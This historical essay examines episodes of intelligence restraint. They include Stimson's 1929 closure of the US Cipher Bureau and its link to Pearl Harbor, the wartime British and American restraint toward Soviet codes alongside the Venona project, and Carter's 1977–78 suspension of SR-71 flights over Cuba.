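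Japan was also slow to learn from the book. Safford writes that a machine system appeared in its diplomatic traffic only in the winter of 1935–36. Until 1938 or 1939, the US Navy kept getting diplomatic ciphers and keys, sometimes before Japan had started using them, from the safe in the New York consulate that had been the source of the naval code in the 1920s. According to a review published by the CIA, the historian Ken Kotani found that Japanese naval officers resisted the idea that the enemy had broken their codes even after their defeat at Midway in 1942.

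Yardley's book probably hastened Japan's move to cipher machines, but did not start it. Frank Rowlett, one of the Army's best codebreakers, thought Yardley's disclosures had helped the United States more than they hurt it, and Nedved agrees that they were a useful warning about weak American ciphers. But the US Navy had been sponsoring an electric cipher machine since 1922, so the warning may only have hastened work that was already under way.

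### The Army and Navy units

The Army decided to form its Signal Intelligence Service (SIS) on May 10, 1929, according to NSA's *Pre-1952 Timeline*, just as Stimson was learning about the Cipher Bureau. NSA's *Signal Intelligence Service* (2021) describes the narrow limits that a Signal Corps review set on the new unit that July. Its staff would compile codes for the Army and train to solve enemy codes in wartime, but they were not to intercept and solve foreign messages for immediate use. The Signal Corps would still accept any intelligence that training happened to produce, which left room for a good deal of codebreaking as practice.

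In April 1930 Friedman hired three former mathematics teachers, Rowlett, Abraham Sinkov and Solomon Kullback, at $2,000 a year each. Sinkov recalled, in remarks transcribed by American Rhetoric, that their arrival brought the staff to six, the size of Yardley's bureau in its last years. Rowlett (1976) remembered that they had almost no useful training material, so the group had to produce its own. Friedman first gave the recruits problems he had designed. He then showed them Yardley's files, which preserved much of what the bureau's staff had known before the closure dispersed them, and had the recruits study the old solutions until they knew them thoroughly.

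The Army had no proper intercept service and got its messages through what Safford calls "backdoor" arrangements. In 1931 the Navy gave the Army every Japanese diplomatic key it had recovered since the closure, with details of the new systems. According to *Cryptologic Challenge*, it did so because the new naval code had arrived together with a surge in diplomatic traffic, and it could no longer cover both. The Navy first proposed to keep the diplomatic messages of Britain, France, Italy and Japan, but according to Safford the Army more or less took over the Japanese ones.

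According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, the Army resumed codebreaking in 1932, and then only part-time. The Army's break therefore lasted two to three years, during which the Navy covered at least the Japanese messages.

The Navy unit grew much faster. Safford counted 7 people in it in 1925, 109 in 1936, 147 in June 1940 and 730 on December 7, 1941. These figures are not directly comparable with the Army's six, because they include the radio operators who intercepted messages and tracked ships. In early December 1941, only about 300 of the Navy's people were officers and clerks in its codebreaking units. Friedman complained that the Navy got three to five dollars for every dollar the Army could obtain for codes and codebreaking. Some years after the 1931 transfer, he added that the Army had done the better work.

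### How the Army solved Purple

The SIS began work on the Red machine in 1936 and soon solved it. The Navy helped by sharing its solution of a similar machine that Japanese naval attachés used. Japan then gave its major embassies a more complex machine, which the Americans called Purple. It passed each letter through electrical circuits that changed as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently at different points in a message.

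The Americans had never seen a Purple machine and had to work out its design from intercepted messages. Purple, like Red, divided the alphabet into a group of six letters and a group of twenty, and enciphered the two groups separately. Rowlett's team solved the six fairly quickly, which gave them scattered letters of the original text, and they filled in the gaps by guessing. Diplomats used stock openings and titles, and sometimes they sent Tokyo the full text of a State Department note, so the team could get a copy from the department.

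The team wrote cribs, which are stretches of known or guessed text, above the enciphered letters and looked for regularities in how the machine treated the group of twenty. In September 1940 Genevieve Grotjan spotted a repeating pattern that showed how the cipher alphabets followed one another. Her colleague Leo Rosen had realized that stepping switches, like those in telephone exchanges, could produce such a sequence. The team used these switches to build a working copy of the machine.

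According to Friedman, the whole effort took almost two years, and Safford writes that it drove some of the people involved close to nervous breakdowns. Having a copy of the machine was not enough to read messages, because Japan changed the key every day. The Navy built more machines, sent one to the British and helped the Army find the daily keys. It eventually discovered how to derive some new keys from old ones.

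### Stimson's explanation

Stimson returned to government as secretary of war in July 1940, two months before the Purple solution, and became a regular reader of decrypted Japanese messages. His memoir, in a passage copied in Friedman (1951), *Memorandum for Captain Dyer*, calls it "a curious irony" that he now depended on the kind of work he had banished from the State Department. It explains that by 1940 world conditions no longer allowed nations to act on mutual trust. In early 1942, Stimson and his assistant John McCloy set up a special unit under the New York lawyer Alfred McCormack to analyze what the codebreakers produced.

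The dates don't fit this explanation well. According to the memoir, the postwar peace began to fail in May 1931, and Japan invaded Manchuria that September. Stimson remained secretary of state until March 1933, but there is no sign that he restored his department's funding for codebreaking. An Army history written in 1946 cites his firm stand against Japan in 1932 as a hint that he had never objected to codebreaking very strongly. Stimson later distinguished between diplomats, who should not read other people's messages, and soldiers, who might have to. That distinction fits the dates better, because under it he could oppose Japan as secretary of state without reopening the bureau, and accept decrypts once he ran the War Department.

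Neither the memoir nor Bundy's letter records Stimson complaining that other countries had kept reading American messages after 1929. His restraint ended because of foreign aggression and a change of office, so its end is weak evidence that rivals had taken advantage of it.

### The closure and Pearl Harbor

Critics make the more serious charge that the closure left the United States unprepared for the Japanese attack of December 7, 1941. Friedman made the best case for this in his 1942 history. He argued that a government cannot recruit expert codebreakers when a war begins, because the work has no civilian equivalent and even clever graduates needed at least five years before they could attack the hardest modern systems. Ciphers usually improve in small steps, so codebreakers can keep up by following each one but may never catch up if they stop. He blamed the Army's trouble with Japanese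 military codes on a lack of money, which left the SIS with so few staff that from 1930 to 1940 they could only follow the diplomatic messages.

Friedman was arguing for a large permanent codebreaking service, which gave him a reason to stress the harm done by neglect, but his general point is sound. If the SIS had started on Purple only in December 1941, it would have needed about two years to solve it, and might have failed.

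The SIS had solved Purple fifteen months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Safford writes that all the important messages from Tokyo to Washington on December 6 and 7 used keys the Americans had already predicted, so only decoding and translation delayed them. The congressional committee that investigated the attack asked how it could have happened when the country had "some of the finest intelligence available in our history". Part of the answer is that Purple carried diplomatic messages, and Tokyo had not told its diplomats in Washington about the plan.

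The Japanese navy's main code was a more likely source of warning. Japan had introduced it in June 1939, and American codebreakers had partly reconstructed it when Japan changed the encipherment on December 1, 1941. They could not read it to a useful extent again until February 1942. The code was the responsibility of the Navy unit, whose funding Stimson's order had not affected.

The closure could still have hurt the Navy's work indirectly. By the winter of 1940–41 the Army had too few Japanese translators to handle the Purple messages and asked the Navy to take half of the messages. In early December 1941 Japanese diplomatic messages took up half of the Navy's translation effort and 12 percent of its decryption effort, including some of its best codebreakers. If the SIS had been larger, more of these people could have worked on the naval code.

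The $15,000 a year lost from the State Department would have paid for seven codebreakers at the salary Friedman offered in 1930, more than doubling his staff. This is an upper limit on what the SIS lost through the closure, because the department would otherwise probably have kept funding Yardley's bureau, which trained nobody, or let its contribution shrink further. The Depression also tightened Army budgets, and both Friedman and Safford write that the scandal over Yardley's book made money harder to get.

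By the end of the 1930s, money was no longer the main problem. *Pacific Buildup* records that the government lifted limits on the Navy unit's size in September 1939, and that in 1940 Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, thought it was harder to find suitable people than to get permission to hire them. This partly supports Friedman, because translators and codebreakers needed in 1940 had to start training years earlier. More money for both services in the mid-1930s might have made the naval code readable sooner, though it is uncertain whether that would have revealed the attack.

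Other weaknesses had little to do with codebreaking budgets. The Army was still sending its intercepts to Washington by mail. *Pacific Buildup* reports that fully up-to-date English texts did not reach Hawaii until March 1942. Stimson's memoir suggests that McCormack's analysts might have noticed Japan's interest in the fleet in Hawaii if they had been working in 1941. The closure probably weakened an already small Army unit, but the failure at Pearl Harbor came mainly from gaps in the Navy's coverage and poor use of the messages Americans could read.

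### Trust and the atomic bomb

Stimson still held to his maxim in 1945. On September 11, ten days before he retired, he applied it to the Soviet Union. In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he gave the chief lesson of his long life as "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". Showing distrust, he added, was the surest way to make someone untrustworthy.

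Stimson thought the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb in four to twenty years. He cared less about the exact date than about whether the Soviets would be willing partners by then. He believed that if the United States negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious and work harder on a bomb of their own. He admitted that his approach was a gamble on their good faith and might help them get a bomb sooner. At Potsdam that summer he had doubted whether it was safe to share the bomb with a police state, but he had since decided that demands for internal reform would only cause resentment.

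He proposed that the United States talk to Britain and then make Moscow a direct offer. The United States would stop improving and manufacturing bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments agreed not to use one without the others' consent. The three might also share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Unlike the 1929 closure, this restraint would be mutual, because each American concession required a matching promise. Washington would also have to tell the other side what it was offering.

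Truman's cabinet discussed the question on September 21. Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson, backed him in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, noting that the proposal did not include giving anyone the secret methods for making bombs. Even so, the proposal ran against wartime policy. Barton Bernstein's *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb* describes how Roosevelt had aimed the bomb project's secrecy at the Soviet Union as well as Germany.

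Truman did not make the direct offer Stimson had proposed, so nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted it. He told Congress on October 3 that he would talk first to Britain and Canada and then to other nations. The matter went to the United Nations, although Stimson had warned that the Soviets would not take a debate among many countries seriously. Bernard Baruch presented a plan there in June 1946 that would have let the United States keep its bombs until international controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, just under four years after Stimson wrote to Truman.

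## Leaving Soviet codes alone during the wartime alliance, 1941–1945

Britain and the United States had already tried some restraint toward the Soviet Union when Stimson asked Truman to trust it in September 1945. Britain stopped at least part of its work on Soviet ciphers after Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, and made it a British ally. In the winter of 1944–45, the Roosevelt administration gave back Soviet code material that American intelligence officers had bought. Soviet agents spied on both countries throughout the war, and from 1943 a small US Army team was secretly trying to read Soviet messages.

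### The British halt

Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939 had made the Soviet Union an important target for British codebreakers. Aldrich's *GCHQ* (2010) describes how their agency, the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), put a listening party in the British embassy in Stockholm. The agency also paid to expand Finland's codebreaking bureau in return for Soviet material.

F. H. Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought GC&CS's results against Soviet codes were modest. It decoded about a quarter of some 4,000 army and police messages and learned nothing of strategic importance from them. Soviet diplomats and spies protected their messages with one-time pads, pages of random digits that hide a text completely if nobody uses a page twice. Moscow had adopted them after Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1927 that Britain had broken Soviet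 codes.

Hinsley disclosed in a 1979 footnote that "all work on Russian codes and ciphers was stopped from 22 June 1941." The one exception was the Soviet weather cipher, which GC&CS read again for a time from October 1942 because Britain needed daily reports on conditions at the eastern front. Antony Percy examines the footnote in Coldspur's *Sonia's Radio* (2016).

Hinsley did not record who gave the order, and his later answers were vague. The journalist Chapman Pincher, who relied on him, believed that a committee called the Y Board issued it after Churchill made clear that the Soviets were now allies. But Hinsley told the historian Anthony Glees that he had no evidence of who had decided and presumed it was the Y Board. Two former officials told Glees that such an order must have come from Churchill. Glees and one of the officials, Lord Sherfield, thought the order sensible because "you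 do not spy on your friends". Britain did not apply this rule consistently, since GC&CS also worked on the messages of the Free French.

Aldrich calls the story that Britain stopped work on Soviet codes "quite untrue". At the end of October 1941, British intelligence chiefs discussed expanding a signals intelligence organization in India that handled Soviet, Persian and Afghan material but no German traffic. In January 1942 and again in early 1943, British and American officials discussed exchanging intercepts from "Slavic nations". Michael Smith accepts that Churchill ordered a halt but thinks officials argued about it for months. By his account, which Percy summarizes, GC&CS closed its Russian section only in December 1941. Polish codebreakers near London took on Soviet military messages, two British groups kept listening to known Soviet frequencies, and British codebreakers were reading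 Soviet traffic again by the summer of 1943. Percy doubts that anyone gave the order.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because much of the evidence against a halt concerns intercepting Soviet messages, not trying to solve them. But in June 1942 Alastair Denniston, who ran the diplomatic side of GC&CS, confirmed in a letter that his staff were working on the messages of several allies and neutrals, including Russia. The evidence therefore best fits a partial halt, in which GC&CS cut back its work on Soviet codes, mostly from the end of 1941, and returned to it within about eighteen months. It probably gave up little, because it could not read messages protected by one-time pads.

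The best-documented British work after that was on radio messages between Moscow and Communist agents in German-occupied Europe. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) dates this program, called ISCOT, to 1943–45. The agents were too scattered to manage one-time pads, so they used a hand cipher based partly on passages from Shakespeare. Aldrich writes that the decrypts mostly showed a dutiful struggle against Germany. Percy, writing on Coldspur, also found in them Stalin's preparations for taking power in Eastern Europe, including an order that provisional governments should at first be "democratic" and not "communist".

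Britain even tried to improve Soviet security. GC&CS learned from German messages that Germany was reading much of the Soviet army's traffic, and in August 1942 it sent an officer, Edward Crankshaw, to warn Moscow. He could only hint at how Britain knew, and Soviet officers rejected the warning because he had no direct evidence to show them.

There is no sign that Britain told Moscow it had cut back its own codebreaking. According to Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996), however, Moscow did hear that the work had resumed. In 1944 Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, told the Soviet secret police and foreign intelligence service, later called the KGB, that British codebreakers had turned to Soviet ciphers.

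### The codes Roosevelt returned

Finland made peace with the Soviet Union in September 1944, and its codebreakers fled to Sweden with hundreds of cases of files and equipment. Their commander offered 200 cases of Soviet material to the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency. According to O'Donnell's *Operatives, Spies and Saboteurs*, the State Department advised against buying it. The OSS later bought the material for about $63,000, probably because the Finns were close to a deal with Sweden, and did not tell the department the details.

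Benson and Warner date the OSS's purchase of the Finnish material to December 1944. O'Toole (1983), reporting in the Washington Post on research by the historian Bradley Smith, describes 1,500 secret documents and four military and diplomatic codes. O'Donnell mentions 1,500 pages, so the OSS had bought only a small part of what the Finns brought out.

Secretary of State Edward Stettinius found out and protested to Roosevelt, who told him to make sure the Russians heard about it at once. On December 27 Stettinius sent the president a memorandum with a cover story. William Donovan, the head of the OSS, would tell Moscow that an American agency had come across the material while dealing with other matters, had kept it from the enemy, and would hand it over if the Soviet government wished. Stettinius expected this to show that Americans were "fully disposed to cooperate" and did not want to keep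 anything the Soviets might want back.

Roosevelt wanted to strengthen a distrustful Stalin in the war against Hitler. Donovan also had his own channel to Soviet intelligence, which CIA's *Memoranda for the President* (1993) documents. He had gone to Moscow in December 1943 and offered to exchange information with Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence. Donovan told Roosevelt that they had talked "on a basis of reciprocity", but the exchange was lopsided. The OSS sent dozens of field reports, studies, and captured German documents. In return it got a 43-page paper on Bulgaria that added little to what Americans already knew, some unhelpful answers about sabotage, and lists of German factories and other industrial targets.

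According to Benson and Warner, Donovan returned the Finnish material in January 1945. O'Toole reports that the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, had all of it by February 15. Ned Putzell, the OSS officer who delivered the codes, remembered that Gromyko was cordial but had "a look of disbelief on his face".

The OSS may well have kept copies. When its station chief in Sweden, Ty Tikander, authorized the payment, he also ordered his staff to photograph the material and leave the films in Stockholm. O'Donnell quotes his note, which is good evidence of what the OSS intended, but writes only that officials "reportedly" made the copies. Benson and Warner found no copies in the CIA and NSA archives, and no record that the Army's codebreakers ever received any. The OSS also kept buying from the Finns, later acquiring four rolls of microfilm with the codes of ten countries, including Britain.

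Smith criticized the return because he thought it guaranteed that the Soviets would change their ciphers just when the United States needed to know their intentions. O'Donnell writes that the Soviets did not change the codes the Finns had broken. Earlier Soviet behavior makes this believable. Finnish troops had captured a KGB codebook in June 1941, and by the end of that year Moscow knew that Germany was trying to use it. The KGB still kept the code until late 1943, apparently because it trusted the one-time pads to protect its messages even if an enemy had the book.

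Gromyko could at least see this act of restraint, but he could not tell whether the Americans had kept copies. Moscow also had reason to doubt that the Americans were leaving Soviet codes alone. Lauchlin Currie, a White House aide, had apparently told Soviet contacts, perhaps in the spring of 1944, that the United States was about to break a Soviet code.

### The Army's secret exception

Currie's tip was premature but had some basis. The US Army had been collecting enciphered Soviet telegrams since 1939, and on February 1, 1943, it began trying to read them. Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence, who gave the order, seems to have feared that Stalin would make a separate peace with Hitler and wanted to be able to warn his superiors. Gene Grabeel, a former schoolteacher, started the project, which was later codenamed Venona.

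The Army succeeded because the Soviets mistakenly used some one-time pad digits for more than one message. A Soviet clerk first used a codebook to turn a message into digits, then added digits from the pad, dropping any tens. If two messages contain the code digits 3 and 7, and the pad digit for both is 9, the clerk sends 2 and 6. A codebreaker can learn nothing from either digit alone, but subtracting 2 from 6 cancels the pad digit and gives 4, the difference between 3 and 7. Codebreakers can then test which common words and numbers would produce such differences.

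In early 1942, when the Soviet Union was under great strain, the KGB's cipher center printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pad pages. It bound them into different pads, so two Soviet offices could unknowingly use the same page. Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs of this in Soviet trade messages in October 1943. In November 1944, Cecil Phillips and his colleagues found that a second system, which later proved to be the KGB's, shared pages with the trade messages. The KGB had changed its messages that May, possibly because of Currie's tip, and the change had made the duplicates easier to find.

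The Army made its main break into KGB messages about a month before the State Department arranged to return the Finnish codes. Copies of the Finnish material probably did not contribute to Venona, though O'Donnell suggests they did. Benson and Warner describe the breakthrough of 1943–46 as purely analytic, achieved without any Soviet codebook.

The codebreakers still had to work out what the code groups meant, and Meredith Gardner began to read parts of KGB messages only in the summer of 1946. That December he found that a 1944 message listed leading scientists in the American atomic bomb project. By the time the codebreaking project ended in 1980, the Americans and their allies had translated about 3,000 messages, many only in part.

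### What Soviet agents were doing

The decrypts and defectors' testimony showed how thoroughly the Soviet Union had spied on its allies. In the autumn of 1941, Stalin seems to have set the priorities for his intelligence officers in the United States. He wanted to know Hitler's plans for the war in Russia, the secret war aims of London and Washington, and whether either might make a separate peace. He also wanted American science and technology, particularly anything about an atomic weapon.

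John Cairncross began working for Soviet intelligence after joining the British Foreign Office in 1936. In the Cabinet Office early in the war, he saw some of the first British thinking about an atomic bomb. He then moved to Bletchley Park, the wartime home of GC&CS, and in 1943 gave the KGB decrypts that warned of the German offensive at Kursk. Aldrich thinks that Moscow took the decrypts more seriously because Cairncross had stolen them, and that Stalin would probably have distrusted the same material if Britain had offered it.

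Government employees in Washington passed documents to a long-time colleague, Gregory Silvermaster, who photographed them. A courier reportedly collected an average of forty rolls of undeveloped film every two weeks. The FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, described the arrangement to the White House in November 1945, after the former courier Elizabeth Bentley had talked to his agents. According to NSA, Venona later confirmed much of what Bentley had said.

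The most valuable secrets came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. At least four agents there reported to the Soviet consulate in New York through couriers. Investigators were led to the physicist Klaus Fuchs by Venona, which also helped them find David Greenglass, an Army enlisted man, and Theodore Hall, a young physicist. Stalin knew about the bomb project long before Truman mentioned it to him in July 1945.

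### Whether restraint helped the spies

Pincher argued that the British halt may have let Stalin's spies work undetected for the rest of the war. That would be true only if GC&CS could have read their messages in time to catch them. The duplicate pad pages began to appear in mid-1942, when the Russian section was closed, so an active section might have noticed them before the Americans did. But the U.S. Army took more than three years from the start of its project to read even parts of KGB messages. A British team that started in mid-1942 and worked at the same pace would have read its first messages in late 1945, after Cairncross had left Bletchley Park and the war had ended.

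The halt did not prompt the spying either. The Soviet Union had recruited Cairncross years earlier, and the war and the bomb gave it strong reasons to spy whatever its allies did. If Moscow knew of Britain's restraint, it ignored it. Soviet spying also did not visibly decline after the return of the Finnish codes. The Soviets learned something about what the Finns had solved, but this did them little good if they kept using those codes.

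The Soviets gained far more from American reluctance to pursue their spies. The FBI arrested Gaik Ovakimian, the senior KGB officer in the country, in May 1941. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the State Department reached an understanding with Moscow that let him go home in July. FBI agents kept watching Soviet officials, but their raids and the prosecutions stopped. As an ally, the Soviet Union could also post large numbers of officials to the United States, including some intelligence officers. The Soviets were exploiting American leniency toward foreign spies, not a decision to spy less.

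A complete halt would have hurt the United States much more than returning the Finnish codes did. Soviet clerks used most of the duplicate pages between 1942 and 1944, and nobody could have recovered their telegrams later if the Army had not been collecting them at the time. Moscow did not see the consequences of its mistake in duplicating the pages until the late 1940s.

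## Carter's suspension of spy flights over Cuba, 1977–1978

President Carter stopped American spy flights over Cuba in early 1977 and resumed them in late 1978, after MiG-23 fighters arrived there from the Soviet Union. Cuba had been keeping a list of the flights, so it could check much more than Moscow, which had no way of knowing whether British and American codebreakers had left its telegrams alone. During the suspension, the United States and Cuba agreed on fishing limits, opened diplomatic offices in each other's capitals and quarreled over Africa. Carter's officials wrote a great deal about these events, and the State Department has published much of it in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, but they rarely mentioned the flights.

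### Why the United States was still flying

After the missile crisis of 1962, American intelligence relied on U-2 spy planes to watch Cuba's forces, Soviet arms deliveries, and visiting Soviet ships and aircraft. Satellites gradually took over this work. By 1970 they supplied most of the photographs, according to *Reconnaissance Aircraft Overflight of Cuba* (1977), a memorandum from the CIA's acting director, E. H. Knoche, to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Returning satellite film to earth took time, so the planes mainly handled urgent requests.

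In mid-1974 the much faster SR-71 replaced the U-2. By then officials recognized that the main reason for the flights was political. The CIA's undated *Overhead Photographic Reconnaissance of Cuba* provides for one flight every three to four months "for political purposes". According to Knoche, the flights reminded Cuba that the United States was watching. They also kept the SR-71 a familiar presence, so that the United States could use it in a crisis without raising the tension.

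Knoche told Brzezinski that intelligence needs no longer justified any of the flights. Cuba resented them as violations of its sovereignty, and Knoche expected its government to see their end as a sign that the United States might want better relations. Satellites could photograph the same places without entering Cuban airspace, so Carter could stop the flights and still get most of the pictures.

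### A gesture without an announcement

The National Security Council discussed the flights on January 26, 1977, six days after Carter took office. The State Department had not yet made a recommendation on them when, shortly afterward, Luers wrote *Cuban Initiative on Fisheries* (1977), a briefing for Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. By April 23, Vance was saying that the flights had been halted. The last one had taken place on January 11, under President Gerald Ford, so Carter stopped the program by not ordering another.

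Carter set out his wider policy on March 15 in *Presidential Directive/NSC-6* (1977). It ordered confidential talks with Cuba that would lead, through "reciprocal and sequential steps", to normal relations. The National Security Archive (2002), a research group that publishes declassified documents, believed that no other president had made this an explicit goal. The directive lists subjects for the talks, including fishing, hijacking, American prisoners and Cuban troops in Angola, but not the spy flights. Halting the flights served the same policy, but Carter did so without waiting to bargain over them in the talks.

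Some of his staff disliked this approach. Robert Pastor, who handled Latin America for the National Security Council, feared that negotiations would bog down once the easy gestures had been made. In *Cuba Policy* (1977), a memorandum to Brzezinski, he advised against making any of them until Cuba had assured Washington of something in return. The National Security Council's *Summary and Conclusions NSC/PRC Meeting Cuba* (1977) records that at a meeting the next day Vance also wanted progress to be reciprocal, but stressed the American interest in getting started.

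Osgood's method of small steps would have required Carter to announce the halt in advance and invite a response. Instead, Cuba had to guess that the flights had stopped. After a visit to Havana, Senator George McGovern told Carter that Raúl Castro, Fidel Castro's brother, had given him the dates and times of the SR-71 flights and asked him to release the list to the press. Raúl noted that the last flight was on January 11 and said that maybe Carter had called them off. The conversation between McGovern and Carter is recorded in the National Security Archive's *President's Meeting with Senators James Abourezk and George McGovern* (1977). The record is dated March 19, but it mentions progress in fishing talks that began on March 24, so the meeting probably took place in April.

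If the schedule of one flight every three to four months still applied, the next was due between mid-April and mid-May, so Raúl Castro was guessing from a gap hardly longer than usual. McGovern suggested that Terence Todman, the diplomat in charge of the talks, should tell the Cubans that Carter had stopped the flights deliberately. Carter liked the idea, but it is unclear whether Todman told them. Vance's outline of what Todman would say in Havana that month does not include this message.

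Fidel Castro talked with McGovern for five hours and said he appreciated the end of American travel restrictions, the attitude of the American negotiators and Carter's moderate language. McGovern did not report that Castro expressed any thanks for the suspension of the spy flights.

### What Cuba did next

Cuba proposed the fishing talks before Carter had decided anything about the flights, so the halt cannot explain the offer, though it may have improved the mood. On January 26, the day the National Security Council discussed the flights, Cuba's deputy foreign minister gave the Swiss ambassador a note for Washington offering direct negotiations over the 200-mile fishing zone that the United States would establish on March 1. Luers could not remember another official Cuban proposal for talks since the two countries broke off relations in 1961. The delegations met in New York in March and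 in Havana in April, where they completed agreements on fishing and a preliminary maritime boundary.

At the end of the Havana round, the Cubans asked how interests sections would work. These are small diplomatic offices that countries without full relations keep in a friendly country's embassy. According to the State Department's *How To Proceed Next With Cuba*, a paper for a policy review in August 1977, Washington sent proposals on May 11, Cuba accepted them on May 30, and the offices were to open on September 1. Carter's directive had already named an American interests section as a subject for the talks. None of these documents connects Cuba's agreement with the flights.

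The evidence on prisoners is slightly more suggestive. Vance complained in *Senator McGovern's Memorandum on Cuba* (1977) that the United States had taken all the steps so far, including "standing-down the reconnaissance overflights". He wanted Cuba to renew an agreement against hijacking, release American political prisoners, let American citizens leave and allow more family visits. By August Cuba had freed 10 of 30 American prisoners, let six American citizens leave and permitted a few family visits. The State Department's paper calls these small gestures in response to American concerns, and elsewhere counts the halted flights among the steps Washington had taken. But it groups the flights with the travel and fishing decisions, the two steps for which Castro had thanked McGovern, and doesn't attribute any release to the halt in flights.

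A much larger release of 3,600 Cuban political prisoners followed. Hideaki Kami (2017), in *The Limits of Dialogue*, attributes it to talks that also involved Cuban exiles in Miami. Vance (1978), in *Contact with Castro's Representative, Jose Luis Padron*, told Carter that by June 1978 Padrón was secretly discussing prisoners with an American diplomat in New York. The last four American political prisoners left Cuba in September 1979, after the flights had already resumed once. If the halt had persuaded Castro to free prisoners, its end should have made him less willing.

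Relations broke down over Africa. Castro had promised McGovern that Cuban troops would leave Angola and said he did not foresee other military activities on the continent. But in August 1977 the CIA estimated that 15,500 Cuban troops and 4,500 civilians were still in Angola, according to the National Security Council's *Policy Review Committee Meeting* (1977). Military intelligence thought that 500 of them had arrived since March. Cuba then sent forces to help Ethiopia against a Somali invasion. On December 2 its envoy in Washington was still saying that Ethiopia had only a few Cuban advisers and no combat units, according to the State Department's *U.S.-Cuban Relations* (1977).

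Washington noticed the deployment without spy flights over Cuba. According to a report on US-Cuban relations held by the University of Maryland, Carter had two visiting congressmen tell Castro that month of his concern about it, and Cuba's aid to Ethiopia slowed the move toward normal relations. A Carter Center paper argues that the Soviet Union and its allies seemed to take advantage of Carter's tolerance, citing the Horn of Africa as an example. That may be a fair criticism of Carter's foreign policy as a whole, but there is no evidence that suspending the flights affected Castro's decision, and he had troops in Angola while the SR-71s were still flying.

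### The MiG-23s

On October 30, 1978, the press reported that the Soviet Union had given Cuba MiG-23s. The State Department wanted to say that it had indications of them and was still looking. *Telephone Conversation with Marshall Shulman re Press Statement on Soviet MIG-23* (Turner, 1978) records that Turner, then CIA director, advised the department to say nothing.

Officials then tried to establish which planes had arrived. The understanding that ended the missile crisis barred offensive weapons from Cuba, so interceptors mattered less than planes built to attack targets on the ground. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* gives their estimate:

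- Cuba might have 12 MiG-23s in all, at least three of them interceptors.
- Observers had sighted one or two ground-attack planes, and there were possibly five to nine.
- The ground-attack planes were either the normal export model or a model that only Soviet forces had used before, partly for nuclear missions. Officials did not know which.

The committee thought either ground-attack model violated the understanding, although nobody present believed the Soviets had sent the planes to undermine it. Vance protested to the Soviet ambassador on November 14. Moscow replied five days later that the planes belonged to the same class as others that had long been in Cuba.

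An SR-71 had apparently flown over Cuba again by early December. Pastor and Peter Tarnoff of the State Department were in Havana from December 2 to 4, and Castro talked to them from 10 p.m. until 3 a.m. In *Conversations in Havana*, Brzezinski advised Carter to read Castro's opening remarks and "his statement about the SR-71 overflight". He thought Castro had chosen the occasion to vent twenty years of rage. Castro also said he could not free the remaining American prisoners at that time, but Brzezinski did not link this refusal to the flight.

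None of these documents describes what the SR-71 photographed or says whether the photographs settled which model of MiG Cuba had. Officials already knew about the MiGs before the flights. Brzezinski (1978), in *Presidential Guidance on Foreign Policy Issues*, informed Vance and the secretary of defense that Carter had eventually chosen to seek Soviet confirmation of what the planes were and to warn that more ground-attack MiG-23s would seriously harm relations. The committee had hoped to get the planes withdrawn. Reassuring photographs could explain Carter's milder response, but he may equally have wanted to protect the arms talks with Moscow.

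### What the United States missed

Carter told reporters on November 20 that the new model had reached Cuba late that spring and that "we have been observing since that time". If so, the United States detected the planes during the suspension, without flying over Cuba. He did not say how, though satellites are the most likely source. Officials lacked detail about the model. The CIA had once kept aircraft ready for urgent questions like this, and an earlier flight might have answered this one before the story reached the press.

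Critics could point to a more embarrassing gap, since American intelligence did not conclude until the summer of 1979 that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade in Cuba. Time's *The Storm over Cuba* reported that officials had known of Soviet troops on the island but not that they formed such a unit. The Wilson Center's Cold War history bulletin explains that the brigade was a remnant of the forces sent in 1962. American planes had therefore flown over it for more than fourteen years before the suspension without anyone identifying it.

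The United States eventually found the Soviet brigade by other means. Time.Graphics' *US reconnaissance flight photographs Soviet tank brigade in Cuba* (2025), a user-made timeline, quotes a September 1979 New York Times account that a Soviet radio message asking to use a Cuban training ground led the Americans there, and that a satellite photographed the troops exercising. The suspension deprived the United States of little intelligence that it could not get in some other way, much as Knoche had predicted.

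### What the halt bought

Vance did not ask Cuba to limit its spying, and there is no sign that Cuba spied less. Carter had not stopped all military flights near the island. In August 1977 a general complained that Cuba was harassing American P-3 naval patrol planes. The Soviet Union kept using Cuba as a base for its own reconnaissance. In War History Online's *Intercept Saratoga*, a retired Soviet navigator recalls flying there in December 1977, apparently to photograph an American aircraft carrier. This looks like routine Cold War work that would have gone on anyway.

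Cuba and the Soviet Union appear to have mostly ignored the restraint. The delivery of Soviet MiGs is the strongest candidate for exploitation, because they arrived while the spy planes were grounded, but the Soviets knew that American satellites were still passing overhead. The officials who discussed the delivery considered three motives: a normal upgrade of Cuba's air force, a test of the American response, and preparation for fighting in Africa. None of them suggested that Moscow was relying on the absence of spy planes. The restraint ended because of a dispute over Soviet weapons, not because either country had been caught abusing it.

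The greater harm was diplomatic. Knoche had warned that regular flights kept the SR-71 from becoming "a major new ingredient" in a crisis, and after a break of almost two years, a single flight angered Castro. The flights had become a way of showing displeasure. Carter responded to the discovery of the brigade in a televised address on October 1, 1979, and announced that the flights would resume, according to The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America*. They had presumably lapsed again after the MiG dispute.

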